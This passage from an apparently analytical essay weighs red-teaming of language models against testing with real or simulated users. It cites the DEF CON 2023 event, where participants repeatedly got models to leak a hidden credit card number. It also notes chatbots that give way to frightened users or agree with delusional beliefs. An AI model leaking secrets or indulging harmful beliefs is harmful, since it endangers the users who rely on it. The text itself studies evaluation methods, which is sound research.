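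One study covered a public event at the 2023 DEF CON security conference, where more than 2,200 people attempted 21 challenges on language models from eight developers. One challenge was to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number, and participants succeeded more than a thousand times. Everyone could agree on what counted as success. But the organisers had fixed the challenges in advance, so the event could not reveal flaws that nobody had anticipated.

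Human attackers face much the same limit as simulated ones. The DEF CON participants were trying to complete challenges, and their success did not show what would happen to someone using the model for advice. Replacing simulated attackers with human ones would therefore not be enough to measure harm to users.

Friedler and colleagues based their position on fieldwork, interviews and other research, but did not measure how many harms red teams miss. If they meant that red teaming can find no failure that depends on how users behave, *SIM-UT* would be a counterexample. Their claim is more convincing if assessing a harm includes finding out what happens to people. The simulation showed that a chatbot would give way to a frightened parent, but not how many parents would then wait until morning.

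They also accept that red teaming can find unexpected failures if outsiders can take part and have full access to the system. They want companies to combine it with impact assessments, external audits and public consultation. Some of them later contributed to *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025). *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* draws on 26 interviews and three public events, and still describes red teaming as a promising approach.

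### Ethical limits on testing with people

Testing with real people would fill some of these gaps, but it can cause the harm it is meant to find. A receptionist who cannot extend a booking during a user test loses a few minutes, whereas a person who follows dangerous medical advice may be seriously harmed. A test with 30,000 real conversations has a 95% chance of revealing a harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, but it would cause that harm three times on average.

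For this reason, researchers often use simulated patients. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026), which evaluates a tool for choosing antidepressants, notes that simulation allows controlled evaluation without human trials. *SimAI* (2026) includes a safety test that uses only simulated psychiatric patients to provoke harmful replies, such as agreement with delusional beliefs. The paper acknowledges that its safety findings depend on the simulator's validity.

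Simulation can also spare human testers some unpleasant work. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes red teaming as labour that particular people do under particular conditions. That work can include writing abusive or violent messages and reading the replies. A model can write the messages, but people still have to read some of the replies to check the judge.

Researchers can study some questions about users with little risk to anyone. Kopka and colleagues obtained ethical approval and informed consent, and their participants decided what to do about someone else's symptoms, so nobody's treatment depended on the advice. However, people may decide differently when the symptoms are their own.

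A safe substitute for weeks of growing dependence is much harder to find. Researchers should not assign vulnerable people to a chatbot they suspect feeds delusions. They could follow consenting adults who already use such a chatbot, with a clinician ready to step in, but the people at greatest risk may be the least willing to take part or the least able to judge the danger.

Excluding people from tests can harm them too. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, a rule it first defended as protective. Gaikwad recounts that when the agency reversed the rule, it acknowledged that testing had in effect fitted drugs to middle-aged white men. Women had been taking those drugs throughout that period. Vulnerable people will likewise use a released chatbot even if the company tested it only on simulations of them, and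 they will do so without a study's consent procedures or supervision.
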